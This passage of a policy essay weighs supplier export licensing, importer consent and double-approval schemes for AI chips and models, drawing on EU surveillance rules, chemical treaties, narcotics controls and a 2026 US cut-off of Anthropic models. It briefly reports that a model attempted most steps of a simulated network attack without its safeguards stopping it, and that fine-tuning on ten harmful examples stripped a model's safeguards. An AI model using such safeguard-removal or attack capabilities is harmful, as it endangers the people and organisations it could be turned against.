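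Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories whose access to chips it wants to restrict, so it has a commercial interest in the restrictions. Its paper also recommends promoting American AI abroad, partly to keep Chinese companies from establishing themselves in foreign markets. This does not make its security argument wrong, but a Malaysian official who reads the paper might reasonably ask which of the recommended controls the company would still support if they helped its competitors.

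### Protecting people from their own government

One explicit purpose of supplier licensing for surveillance equipment is to protect people in the recipient country. European companies sell equipment that intercepts phone calls, monitors internet traffic or breaks into computers. Police can use it to investigate murders, but also to follow journalists and opposition politicians.

The European Union controls exports of cyber-surveillance items under Regulation 2021/821, its main law on dual-use goods. The law defines these items as dual-use products specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. Many are on the EU's control list and always need a licence. Article 5 covers unlisted products, so that a company cannot escape control merely because its technology is new.

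Suppose an Italian company wants to sell an unlisted monitoring system to a foreign interior ministry. The sale needs a licence if the Italian authorities inform the company that the ministry intends, or may intend, to use the system for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. If the company learns of such an intention through its own checks, it must tell the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. Member states may also pass laws requiring a licence when an exporter only has grounds to suspect such an intention.

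The test therefore concerns what the buyer will do to people, whether or not the sale threatens Italy. The European Commission published guidelines in October 2024 on how exporters should investigate their customers. For example, a company might look at the buyer's past conduct and check whether local courts supervise surveillance.

Importer consent would achieve nothing when an interior ministry wants to buy AI tools to monitor journalists' phones. The ministry consents by placing the order, and the journalists have no part in the decision. A government deciding on pesticide imports under the Rotterdam Convention can at least plausibly speak for the farmers who might be poisoned, but a government cannot speak in the same way for people it intends to persecute.

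EU member states received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance products in 2024, according to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. Of these, 233 were for telecommunications interception systems, 46 for communications monitoring and 18 for intrusion software, which breaks into devices.

EU member states rarely refuse to license dual-use exports. The European Commission counted 487 refusals across all dual-use goods in 2024, worth €0.2 billion or 0.01% of all the goods the EU exported. Member states issued 18,549 individual licences in the same year, about 38 for every refusal. The Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts* (2026) attributes the refusals to security risks in how buyers would use the goods. China was the largest destination for EU dual-use exports, with 25% by value.

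A low refusal rate doesn't prove that the controls are weak, since companies may abandon sales they expect officials to block. But outsiders cannot easily check whether the controls are weak. Inside Telecom's *EU Failing to Curb Surveillance Exports to Rights-Abusing Regimes, Report Warns* describes a complaint from Human Rights Watch that the EU reports types of technology separately from destination countries. Readers can learn that a member state licensed intrusion software and which countries received surveillance products, but not which country received the intrusion software.

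The human-rights test would also exclude much of AI. A general-purpose model is not specially designed for covert surveillance, so it would probably fall outside Article 5 even if a police force used it to search millions of intercepted messages.

### Who is protected

Supplier licensing protects the supplier state's own population first, because that state's government chooses the tests, reviews the applications and answers to its voters if something goes wrong. The protection covers only dangers that come back from abroad.

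Allies and third states benefit when their interests match the supplier's. If the United States refuses chips to a group that attacks banks around the world, Japanese and Brazilian banks become safer without their governments doing anything. But neither government can demand a refusal, and the United States can change its policy for reasons unrelated to them, as it did with the H200.

People in the recipient country have the weakest claim. None of the tests for whether the new server near Kuala Lumpur needs a US licence concerns possible harm to Malaysians, although US officials may consider repression when they review an application. Article 5 does make such harm a reason for control, but the people it covers still depend on foreign officials to find out what the buyer intends and to refuse a sale that would benefit a company from the officials' own country.

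## The case for giving the recipient state a decision

Governments that depend on foreign AI have two different complaints, and politicians often use the word "sovereignty" for both. The first is exposure to technology that the recipient state has not assessed and cannot supervise. The second is exclusion, when a supplier withholds or withdraws a technology and the recipient has no say.

The same AI system can cause both exposure and exclusion. Suppose a Malaysian ministry uses a foreign model to help decide welfare claims. If the model wrongly rejects people with irregular incomes and nobody in the ministry can find out why, that is exposure. The supplier state could later cause exclusion by ordering the developer to switch the model off, leaving claims to pile up.

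Importer consent would help only with exposure. Malaysia could refuse the model at the start, but a right to refuse would not keep the model running. Preventing exclusion requires something closer to a guarantee of supply. The remedies can conflict. A government that fears exclusion may choose an open-weight model because no foreigner can switch it off, but anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards.

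### Technology that the recipient has not assessed

The argument from sovereignty starts from the point that a government can reasonably object to taking the blame for a risk it could not refuse. If the welfare model makes mistakes, claimants will complain to Malaysian courts and politicians, who may have had no chance to examine it.

A model's risks also depend on where people use it. The Tony Blair Institute's *How leaders in the Global South can devise AI regulation* advises governments to consider how particular risks appear locally. A developer might test the welfare model thoroughly in English and learn little about how it handles a claim written in Malay or Tamil. Even if the developer shared all its results, Malaysian officials would have questions that only local tests could answer.

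South Centre's *Input for the Human Rights Council Advisory Committee* (2026) argues that when public bodies run core tasks on proprietary systems built and maintained abroad, real authority can move from officials to the vendor. South Centre is an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries. For example, a vendor's update might make Malaysia's welfare model stricter about incomplete forms. More people would then lose benefits, although no Malaysian official had decided to change the policy.

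Consent before first use would not prevent this unless the rule also covered updates. South Centre therefore recommends that governments buy only systems that outsiders can audit and that work with other software, make vendors liable for automated decisions, and require that local staff can maintain critical systems. Local maintenance would also reduce the risk of exclusion. But a government can impose these conditions only on what it buys, and many of its citizens will use foreign models it did not buy.

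The sovereignty argument is weaker when the harm crosses borders, since Malaysia's refusal of a model would not protect its banks from criminals who use it elsewhere. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) argues that national regulation may not control the risks of AI even within the country that adopts it.

Recipients also argue that the supplier should share what it knows. The developer and its government already have the test results, so passing them on costs little, while repeating the tests could be expensive. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2022), which reports on UN environmental talks, similarly wrote that trade in chemicals and waste is often opaque and that developing countries need information to know whether imports are hazardous. The Bulletin's *Rotterdam Convention* describes the treaty's aim as shared responsibility between exporting and importing countries.

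In June 2026, US officials issued an order against Anthropic but published neither the order nor their evidence. A Malaysian official therefore could not tell from the public record whether someone might already have used Fable 5 to find weaknesses in a Malaysian bank's software. A duty modelled on the Rotterdam Convention would have required the United States to tell other governments what it had restricted and why.

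A government could receive such notices without having any right to refuse, as Angela Blackwell complained of the American pesticide notices in 1980. But a right to refuse is of little use to officials who do not know what they are refusing, so supporters of importer consent want governments to have both the notice and the right.

### What European companies may sell abroad

Another argument for importer consent is that supplier states should not sell abroad what they ban at home. In AI, the clearest case comes from the European Union, whose AI Act prohibits certain practices. These include some forms of social scoring, or rating people by their behaviour or personal characteristics and treating them badly as a result. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the bans began on 2 February 2025 and cover practices that "inherently violate fundamental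 rights and Union values".

The Act appears to let European companies export such systems. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, it covers providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service in the Union, wherever the providers are based. It also covers deployers (organisations that use AI systems) located in the Union, and foreign providers and deployers if the system's output is used in the Union. Springlex's *Article 2 Scope*, an unofficial copy with the definitions added, defines "placing on the market" as first making a system available on the Union market.

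Suppose a French company builds a social-scoring system and sells it to an interior ministry outside the EU, which installs it on its own servers. The sale seems to fall outside the EU AI Act, because the company has not placed the system on the EU market or supplied it for use there, the ministry is not a deployer in the EU, and nobody uses the scores in the EU. The answer might change if the company ran the system for the ministry from servers in France, because a regulator could argue that the company was itself a deployer located in the EU.

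The EU's export-control law would probably not fill the gap either, because a ministry could score its citizens using ordinary tax and police records, without covert surveillance.

*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European Digital Rights (EDRi) and other campaign groups, agrees that EU companies can still export AI systems that they are banned from selling in the EU. The paper responds to amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026. These ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, but the paper criticises the negotiators for again not restricting exports.

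Campaigners had raised the problem while the EU was drafting the Act. When negotiations between the EU institutions began, Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights* called for EU-based providers to meet the same requirements when their systems affect people outside the Union. Amnesty International wanted the Act to ban exports of any system whose use is banned in the EU, a demand reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU AI Act at risk as European Parliament may legitimize abusive technologies*.

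Amnesty International accused lawmakers of a "flagrant double-standard" in *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse*. It pointed out that China had used digital surveillance systems from French, Swedish and Dutch companies in its mass surveillance of Uyghurs and other mainly Muslim groups, and that police in occupied East Jerusalem had used cameras from a Dutch company.

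EuroMed Rights' *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (8 December 2023) reported that member states were pushing to allow exports of banned systems. After the provisional deal, Amnesty International said that the negotiators had failed to ban these exports, including exports of social scoring systems. EDRi published a joint statement in March 2024 that reached the same conclusion about the agreed Act.

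Different rules at home and abroad can reasonably be defended for products such as DDT, whose benefits vary between countries, but this defence does not work well for social scoring. If European lawmakers banned social scoring because it violates people's basic rights, it is hard to see why it would be acceptable in another country. Lawmakers could still say that they have no authority over how other countries govern, or that a competitor elsewhere would make the sale anyway, but neither reply explains why a European company should be free to profit from it.

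Amnesty, though, wanted an outright export ban, which is a form of supplier control, and the campaigners did not ask for importer consent. A ban makes sense for social scoring because the buyer would often be the government that intends to misuse the system. Consent would be more useful for an app that generates sexual images of real people, since a recipient government has no obvious reason to want the app and could plausibly refuse it on behalf of the victims. So recipients have strong grounds to complain about the double standard, but it only sometimes supports giving their governments the decision.

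### The missing proposal for AI import consent

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply prior informed consent to AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the nearest argument, applying the precautionary principle from international law to AI. On a strong reading of the principle, governments should not authorise the sale of AI products until they fully understand the possible harms, including any threat to human survival. On a weaker reading, governments may restrict a product before the science is settled but do not have to.

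The weaker reading could help a recipient defend an import restriction under trade law. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* cites an asbestos dispute in which the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled that a state may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources. A government could therefore restrict an AI system even if most experts thought it safe. But this would only govern market access, because the supplier state would have no duty to send information or hold the system back.

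A full proposal would also have to say what requires consent. The drafters might copy the Rotterdam Convention's test, which requires bans in two regions, and count the EU's prohibition of social scoring as one of the two. But the EU bans a practice, and a ministry could carry it out with a general-purpose model that millions of people also use to write letters. Malaysia would have to decide whether to refuse the model or only that use of it. If it refused only the use, no one could enforce the refusal at the border.

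Timing would also be difficult, because a developer may replace a model every few months, whereas a chemical stays the same for decades and one decision about it can last. If each version needed new consent, recipients would soon have more notices than they could read, but if consent covered all later versions, they would be approving models that did not yet exist.

### Losing access in June 2026

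Reactions to the June order were almost entirely about exclusion. The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau said that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying and British hospitals were piloting. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quoted both men within days of the order. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the French president also warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

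Anthropic had given Canada's government access to Mythos, its most powerful model, earlier the same month, according to *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (Rieger, 2026). Canadian commentators concluded that middle powers needed to guarantee their access to foreign models. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, which stands to gain if customers start to distrust American suppliers, called the US ban a "massive wake-up call".

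Some of these worries predated the June order, which gave governments an actual case to point to. Earlier that month, the European Commission had proposed measures to strengthen Europe's own chips, AI and cloud computing, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, warned against depending on others for technology that keeps hospitals and power grids running. Canada's new AI strategy had promised to give Canadians more choice of AI tools through alliances with like-minded countries.

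Importer consent would not have helped any of them. Even if Britain had had an absolute right to refuse Fable, its hospitals would still have lost the model on 12 June. Customers who reached the models through large cloud companies lost them too, because the order bound Anthropic regardless of which company resold its service. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had to stop in the middle of a task.

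Fable returned within weeks, but customers had already learned that they could lose access to it. James Lewis, a technology policy specialist at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), wrote after the ban ended that doubts about American reliability were justified. He expected European and Asian customers to look for less erratic suppliers and thought that in practice they would turn to China. Chinese open-weight models are attractive partly because no government can suddenly switch off a copy that someone already has.

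A supplier could answer that no country has a right to another country's best technology. This is a strong reply to a government that has never had access, since that government has lost nothing it relied on. The argument is less convincing once a hospital has paid for a service and reorganised its work around it. The supplier may still have good reason to withdraw a dangerous model, but it could at least give notice and explain its decision.

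### Guarantees of continued access

Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to negotiate such guarantees, as many already do for energy and defence supplies. They ask for published criteria for restrictions, consultation beforehand, exceptions for allies, and remedies when a supplier cuts off access. Recipients would have no veto, so the United States could still restrict a model, but other governments would know what to expect and would have a chance to object.

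If Britain had received even a week's notice in June, hospitals testing Fable could have moved their trials to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic never withdrew. US officials might also have learned through consultation that an order based on nationality would stop much harmless work. An urgent threat could leave no time for notice or consultation, so an agreement would probably need an emergency clause, and the supplier would be tempted to use that clause often.

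Recipients have some bargaining power. Woodward and Rogoyski point to the Dutch company ASML, which leads the world in machines for printing advanced chips, and to Taiwan's dominance in making the chips. Most countries have nothing comparable to offer, and an exception for allies would do little for Malaysia or Brazil. To get a guarantee, a government may also have to give up some of the independence it was trying to protect. The United Arab Emirates secured an agreement with the United States for a huge AI campus, but in return accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

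Even a generous guarantee might not reassure anyone. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Despite decades of alliance with the United States, Europe still paid for its own system, Galileo. Woodward and Rogoyski think AI guarantees would be even harder to believe, because private companies control the models and have obligations to shareholders and creditors.

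They therefore recommend that organisations use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from both the United States and China, and store the weights of an open model in their own country as a fallback. A country that did this would still depend on others. Moonshot, for example, recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI chips, which most countries would have to import. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic computing capacity for running such models would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That is far less than the cost of training a leading model, but the government would also become responsible for checking that the open model was safe.

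One objection is that the June order was an aberration because it lasted less than three weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown it works, and that the US review of new models before release suggests a lasting policy. Another objection is that export controls on software eventually fail, as American limits on encryption did in the 1990s. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that this may happen, but argue that a country could still lose months or years of access while its attackers used models that had leaked or were already public.

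### What recipient governments ask for at the UN

In UN debates, too, governments that depend on foreign technology have mostly complained about exclusion. In December 2021 the General Assembly adopted resolution 76/234, a Chinese proposal on the peaceful uses of technology that expressed concern about undue restrictions on exports to developing countries. Fewer than half of the UN's 193 members voted for it, and the United States and most of its allies voted against it. The Assembly adopted a similar resolution the next year, again over their opposition.

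In July 2024, a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity passed without a vote. Governments evidently found it easier to agree that poorer countries should have more AI than that export controls were keeping it from them. None of these resolutions is binding, so they do not oblige the United States to sell chips.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and scheduled its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026. South Centre wanted the Dialogue to let every state help identify standards, however little technology it had. It also insisted that each state keep the right to make its own rules. In its view, critics apply "digital double standards" when they call regulation by developing countries authoritarian but accept similar rules from rich countries as protecting national security.

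Access was also a central theme of India's AI summit in February 2026. According to South Centre, its New Delhi Declaration promotes the "Democratic Diffusion of AI" and treats the technology as public infrastructure that should not belong exclusively to companies. South Centre also makes its own demands for technology transfer, including ways around restrictive intellectual property rules, and for a share of the benefits when foreign companies build data centres that use local energy.

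South Centre supports prior informed consent under the Basel Convention only for electronic waste, and does not suggest extending the procedure to AI systems. This is consistent with its other priorities, since a government trying to obtain more AI has less reason to put diplomatic effort into a right to refuse it.

### Objections to relying on the recipient's consent

Critics of importer consent point out that a government may not represent its people. The objection seems right when a ministry buys software to monitor journalists, but it is much less persuasive for the welfare model or a hospital's diagnostic system, where the government usually wants the technology to work. Malaysians also have more influence over their own government than over the US Commerce Department.

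Openness could make a government's consent more representative. The Cartagena Protocol requires parties to consult the public, under their own laws, when deciding on modified organisms. South Centre wants states to keep public registers of the AI systems they use, listing each system's risk level and known limitations. A welfare claimant's lawyer could then find out that a ministry used an AI model and challenge its use. But a repressive government could leave its worst systems off the register.

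Poor states may also lack the means to assess what they receive, as Malaysia's Pesticides Board assessed paraquat. Supporters reply that countries can share assessments. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, and a week later British and American government testers published a preliminary study of its hacking abilities. Governments with no testers of their own could read the study four days before the company's deadline for releasing the weights. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

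Shared assessments have limits, however. The study covered hacking, so Malaysian officials could not learn from it how well the model handled welfare claims in Malay. It also came from two governments with their own interests, one of them the main competitor of the country where the model was made. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that national testing and its staff would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. If ten countries shared a $30 million programme, each would pay $3 million, which is more realistic for small states, but they would have to agree on what to test.

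If silence counted as refusal, a country with no testers would at least keep out models it had not examined. But it might also go without a useful medical model because nobody had time to answer the notice.

The hardest objection to answer is that a government may not be able to consent freely when it depends on the supplier. Malaysia's prime minister used the words "no other choice" when he accepted an American condition on chip exports. A supplier could also offer chips, cloud services and a model as one package, so a country that refused the model would lose the chips too.

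For waste, the Basel Convention's Ban Amendment deals with this problem by making poor countries' consent irrelevant. According to the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*, the parties adopted it in 1995 because some thought the Convention was too limited.

That solution suits waste better than AI. A poor country that can no longer accept hazardous waste loses some income but avoids the poison. If rich countries withheld AI from it for its own protection, the country could lose hospital software and defences against hackers, and it would again complain of being excluded. Making AI easier to refuse would probably be better, for example by forbidding suppliers to withhold other products as punishment when a country turns one down. Large suppliers would have little reason to accept such a rule unless many recipients demanded it together.

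## The case for requiring approval from both states

An export licence alone gives the recipient state no say, and importer consent is no safeguard if that state's government wants the dangerous use. Requiring approval from both states addresses both problems by letting either one stop a transfer. Governments have regulated the international trade in narcotic drugs this way for about a century, and many now apply a similar rule to firearms.

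### How a morphine shipment gets two approvals

Britain first used the system during the First World War. The League of Nations' *Studies and Documents regarding the Working of the System of Import Certificates* (1935) records that the League approved it in 1921 and that a 1925 Geneva convention made it a legal duty. Its modern form is in Article 31 of the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a 1961 UN treaty.

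Suppose a licensed wholesaler in Kuala Lumpur orders 10 kilograms of morphine from a British manufacturer. The wholesaler first applies to Malaysia's drug authority. If the authority agrees, it issues an import authorisation that names the drug, the quantity, both companies and the period in which the morphine must arrive. It also issues an import certificate, which the wholesaler sends to the manufacturer.

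The manufacturer must present this certificate when it applies for a British export authorisation. Before granting one, British officials check that the certificate is genuine. They must also compare the order with Malaysia's estimate of how much morphine it will need that year. If the estimate is 50 kilograms and 45 have already arrived, Britain may not knowingly allow another 10 unless Malaysia first raises the estimate.

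One copy of the export authorisation travels with the morphine, and the British government sends another directly to the Malaysian government. When the shipment arrives, Malaysia writes the amount received on the authorisation and returns it to Britain. If Britain recorded 10 kilograms leaving and Malaysia recorded 8 arriving, both governments would know that 2 kilograms were missing.

In the certificate, Malaysian officials confirm that the buyer is lawful and the purchase has a legitimate purpose, which British officials could not easily find out for themselves. But Article 31 does not oblige Britain to export just because Malaysia has agreed. British officials might refuse because they suspect the wholesaler of supplying traffickers in Thailand, which Malaysian officials may have missed or been bribed to ignore.

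Officials in the 1930s already worried that merchants might forge the certificate. The League of Nations committee recommended that the importing authority send a duplicate directly to the exporting authority, so that a forged certificate would have no matching duplicate. Governments can now exchange both authorisations electronically.

### Evidence from the drug trade

The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors the UN drug treaties, has evidence that the procedure works. Some of its best evidence concerns psychotropic medicines, such as sedatives and stimulants. A 1971 treaty required both approvals for the most tightly controlled of these medicines but not for those in two lower categories. During the 1970s and 1980s, large amounts of the medicines in the lower categories passed from legal international trade into illegal markets.

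In resolutions in 1985, 1987 and 1993, the UN asked governments to require approval from both states for trade in psychotropic substances too, and all the major trading countries now do. In its report for 2024, the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) said it had identified only one recent case of these substances leaking from international trade. Better policing or changes in demand may also have helped, and the INCB is judging a system it helps to run. Still, the leaks were in trade that did not require both approvals, and they nearly stopped after governments introduced that requirement.

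This success concerns only drugs that enter legal trade. Traffickers who make fentanyl in their own laboratories do not apply for certificates.

Having two records also helps only if someone compares them. In 2024 the INCB asked 32 countries about narcotics figures that did not match their trading partners' figures. Of the 21 that had replied by November, most had made clerical or technical errors. For psychotropic substances, it asked 114 governments about 745 discrepancies in the 2022 figures, and only 65 governments replied. Exporting governments also sometimes fail to check the limits set by the importing country's stated needs. In 2023, psychotropic exports exceeded those limits in 150 cases.

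Many governments rely on advance notice, a lighter procedure, for the chemicals used to make drugs. Mishra (2026), in *UN drug alert stops shipment*, reports that more than 190 countries and territories used an online system to monitor over 34,000 planned shipments in 2025. In March 2025, the system helped authorities stop three tons of a chemical that could have produced between 1.4 and 3.3 tons of fentanyl. According to the UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026), the chemical had come under international control only three months earlier. So notice can work without a separate certificate for every shipment, if officials read it in time.

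### Firearms and countries of transit

The United Nations' *Protocol against the Illicit Manufacturing of and Trafficking in Firearms* (2001) also covers countries of transit. Suppose a Turkish company sells 500 hunting rifles to a dealer in Brazil and ships them through Spain. Under Article 10, Turkey must verify that Brazil has issued an import licence before it issues an export licence. Turkey must also have written notice from Spain, before shipment, that Spain has no objection, so the rifles may not leave if Spain does not answer.

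The Protocol classes a transfer as illicit trafficking if any of the three countries has not authorised it, and each party must make intentional trafficking a crime. Manufacturers must mark every rifle so that officials can trace it, and governments must keep the tracing information for at least ten years. However, Brazil has to confirm the rifles' arrival only if Turkey asks, whereas the narcotics treaty requires confirmation every time.

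*SALW Import and transfer controls factsheet* (2024), from the Belgian research institute IPIS, reports that the Protocol has 126 parties. The United States is not one of them. The Protocol's effect is harder to judge than that of the drug treaties because it gives no international body the job of comparing exporters' and importers' figures, as the INCB does for drugs. It also exempts sales from one government to another. The same exemption in a rule for AI would leave a large gap, since some of the most worrying buyers are governments.

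### Proposals to share authority over AI

Researchers have suggested several ways to give recipients a say in decisions about AI, mostly by attaching conditions to trade. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies, as meeting shared standards. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would let a country buy large numbers of the most advanced chips only if an international agency found that it regulated AI properly. It is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which ties nuclear exports to international safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski want suppliers to guarantee access on agreed terms.

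| | Certification of countries | Secure Chips Agreement | Access guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The new organisation certifies countries, and members enforce the result through their trade laws | An international agency judges compliance, and chip-producing states withhold chips from countries that fail | The supplier state, using published criteria and after consulting the recipient |
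| What the recipient promises | To meet the shared standards and, as a member, keep out goods made with AI from uncertified countries | To regulate advanced AI to the agency's standard and track its chips | Whatever the two governments negotiate, such as security rules for data centres |
| What the recipient receives | Access to members' markets | Permission to buy advanced chips in bulk | Notice, a chance to object, and a remedy if access ends |
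| Whether it gains a power to refuse AI | Only a duty to refuse goods linked to uncertified countries | No | No |

Suppose Malaysia joined the certification scheme and Brazil failed to qualify. Malaysia would have to keep out a Brazilian tractor that ran on Brazilian AI software, even if its own officials had tested it and found it safe. If Brazil qualified, the scheme would give Malaysia no new right to refuse the tractor, although Malaysia's ordinary import laws would still apply. Certifying whole countries avoids a separate decision about every product, but customs officers would need to know where the AI in a product's supply chain came from, which they cannot determine by inspecting the goods.

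Trager and colleagues also suggested that members could deny specialised hardware to uncertified countries. This might persuade a small country to comply, but it would be much harder to use against the United States or China. If the United States failed certification, a member such as Malaysia would have to give up either many American goods or its membership.

Three years later, no such organisation exists. Several governments have linked their AI testing institutes in a network, but it does not certify countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) suggests that even willing governments would struggle to agree on a standard. Some governments ban certain AI and others allow it under conditions, so an agreement written for one approach would be hard to fit into the law of a country that takes the other. Countries also differ on whether anything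 happens when a required evaluation finds a problem. A certifying body would have to decide whether to certify a country that requires testing but has no power to act on the results.

The Secure Chips Agreement would need fewer members. Belfield says the companies that matter are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He and his co-authors estimate that the chips in question are less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. A country that lost its approval would keep the chips it had, but they would soon be out of date. It could buy new ones once it complied again.

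One proposal would start with a registry of who owns each chip, using reports from as few as six companies. Random audits would follow, and later chips would have built-in security features. One such feature, remote enforcement, would slow or disable a chip unless it kept receiving a signed approval. This would discourage smuggling, but if the supplier state controlled the approvals, it could switch off a data centre in Malaysia, for example, years after the sale.

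Multiparty control could give the recipient more power than any other feature of the proposal. A large training run would start only after every designated party had approved it cryptographically. If Malaysia were one of those parties, it could block a training run on its own territory, whatever the supplier and the data centre's customer wanted. Belfield compares the feature to distributing a veto, but presents it as protection against diversion and does not say that the host country would have a veto.

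He expects critics to call the agreement unfair, as they do the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it separates countries that are allowed to have a dangerous technology from those that are not. Large chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it. He answers that US controls already restrict the world market and will probably continue, while his agreement would at least offer excluded countries, including China, a way to regain access.

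The idea has remained at the design stage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats it as one of several settings in which governments might use security features on chips, and notes that international inspectors would have substantially different requirements for those features than a national regulator would. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a similar division of work, in which an international council would set the rules for chip exports and national agencies would grant or refuse each licence. They suggest that the G7, the OECD or the UN could convene the council. Of the three, Malaysia belongs only to the UN, so the choice of convener could decide whether it had any say in the rules. Even if it did, the exporting state would still decide on each order.

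### What double approval for AI could look like

None of these proposals copies the narcotics procedure, although it would suit chips fairly well. Some sales of H200 chips to China have already had to satisfy both US and Chinese controls, but no treaty linked the two governments' decisions.

Suppose a Malaysian data centre orders 1,000 H100s. Malaysian officials would check that the company exists and that the site has enough electricity for the chips, and find out who the customers will be. They would then issue a certificate for 1,000 chips at that address and send a copy directly to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The Bureau would apply its own tests before granting a licence. When the chips arrived, Malaysian inspectors would count them and report their serial numbers. If only 600 arrived, the Bureau would know that 400 were missing.

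Requiring approval from both states could have made some smuggling harder. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a US case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide where they were going. Naming a false destination is riskier if that country's government has to confirm the order and later the delivery. But smugglers could still order through a real company and move the chips after inspectors leave.

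Hospitals use up morphine, but a chip lasts for years, and its owner can rent it to a new customer every day. The two governments would therefore need to inspect chips repeatedly and set a rule for which changes of customer require new approval. They would also have to agree on whether renting to a Chinese company counts as diversion.

For a model that runs on the developer's machines, the approvals would have to cover the service, because the developer ships nothing to the importing country. Malaysia might approve a model for use in hospitals, and the United States might license the developer to serve Malaysian customers. Approval could extend to later versions unless tests showed a substantial change, so officials would not have to review every update. Malaysia could refuse a model that gave poor medical advice in Malay even if the United States saw no danger in exporting it.

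If an interior ministry wanted AI to track journalists, the supplier state could still refuse to license the export. The journalists would depend on the supplier state to refuse, as they do under ordinary export licensing.

### Delay, refusal and open weights

The most common worry about requiring two approvals is that they slow down useful trade. If each government independently approved 90% of worthwhile orders, only 81% would go ahead (0.9 × 0.9). Two three-month reviews would take six months if done one after the other, which is a long time for a buyer of chips that go out of date quickly.

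The morphine trade gives some reason for concern about requiring both states' approval. The INCB reports that about 33 tons of morphine went directly to patients in 2022, of which low- and middle-income countries received only 4.75 tons. There was no shortage of raw material. According to the INCB (2026), some governments may have submitted estimates that were lower than their patients' needs. Exporters are supposed to stay within a country's estimate, so patients can be left in pain if an official sets it too low.

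Double approval is one of several causes that keep morphine from patients, along with cost, commercial interests and poor medical training. Governments can also simplify the procedure where delay would do more harm than the product. The drug treaties allow simpler controls in emergencies, and the firearms protocol allows them for temporary movements such as hunting trips. An AI rule could exempt small chip orders, as the diffusion rule did, or let both governments review an application at the same time.

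Like importer consent, double approval gives nobody a right to be supplied, so it would not have prevented the June 2026 order against Anthropic. Governments that mainly fear exclusion may therefore see little benefit in it without an access guarantee. They might certify every import, and then the procedure would improve the records but add no real check.

Neither state's approval requirement would restrict open weights once a developer had published them. Gomes reports that by 2025 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and that people could run reduced versions of some on ordinary computers. Gomes argues that if governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, users will turn to informal channels where nobody can see what they are doing.

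Controlling downloads would also miss some of the danger in closed models. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. The method worked on an open model and on a closed one whose developer sold further training as a service. Gomes would therefore build more of the control into the chips that run and modify models, under an international body with a role like the nuclear agency's. But older chips without these controls would remain in use, as would ordinary computers that can run small models.

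## Whether recipient states can already refuse AI without a treaty

A government can already ban AI imports and services on its own territory under domestic law, and several have done so. The United States licensed Nvidia chips for export to China, but China has kept most of them out of the mainland. Other governments have restricted chatbots. These cases weaken one argument for importer consent, which is that recipient states have no way to refuse AI today.

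### China's response to the H20

In 2025 the best AI chip Nvidia could offer China was the H20, which it had made less powerful to stay within US limits. The United States began requiring licences for it in April and issued the first ones in July.

On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, meaning hidden features that would let outsiders track the chip or switch it off. The regulator cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and pointed to calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. The regulator is not known to have published any evidence of a backdoor.

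According to press reports, Chinese officials discouraged companies in August from buying the H20, especially for government work, but China did not announce an import ban. Nvidia later reported about $50 million in quarterly H20 sales, less than 0.1% of its $57 billion total revenue for the quarter (*NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025).

Beijing was probably not the only cause. Nvidia also blamed stronger competition in China, and the American terms were unsettled. Fortune (2025) reported in August that the US government wanted 15% of the proceeds but had not published a regulation to collect it.

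### How many H200s reached the mainland

When the United States relaxed its policy on the more powerful H200 in January 2026, China blocked the chip within days. According to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*, customs authorities told agents that H200s could not enter the country. Officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the chips unless necessary. One person briefed on the matter said the wording was so severe that "it is basically a ban for now".

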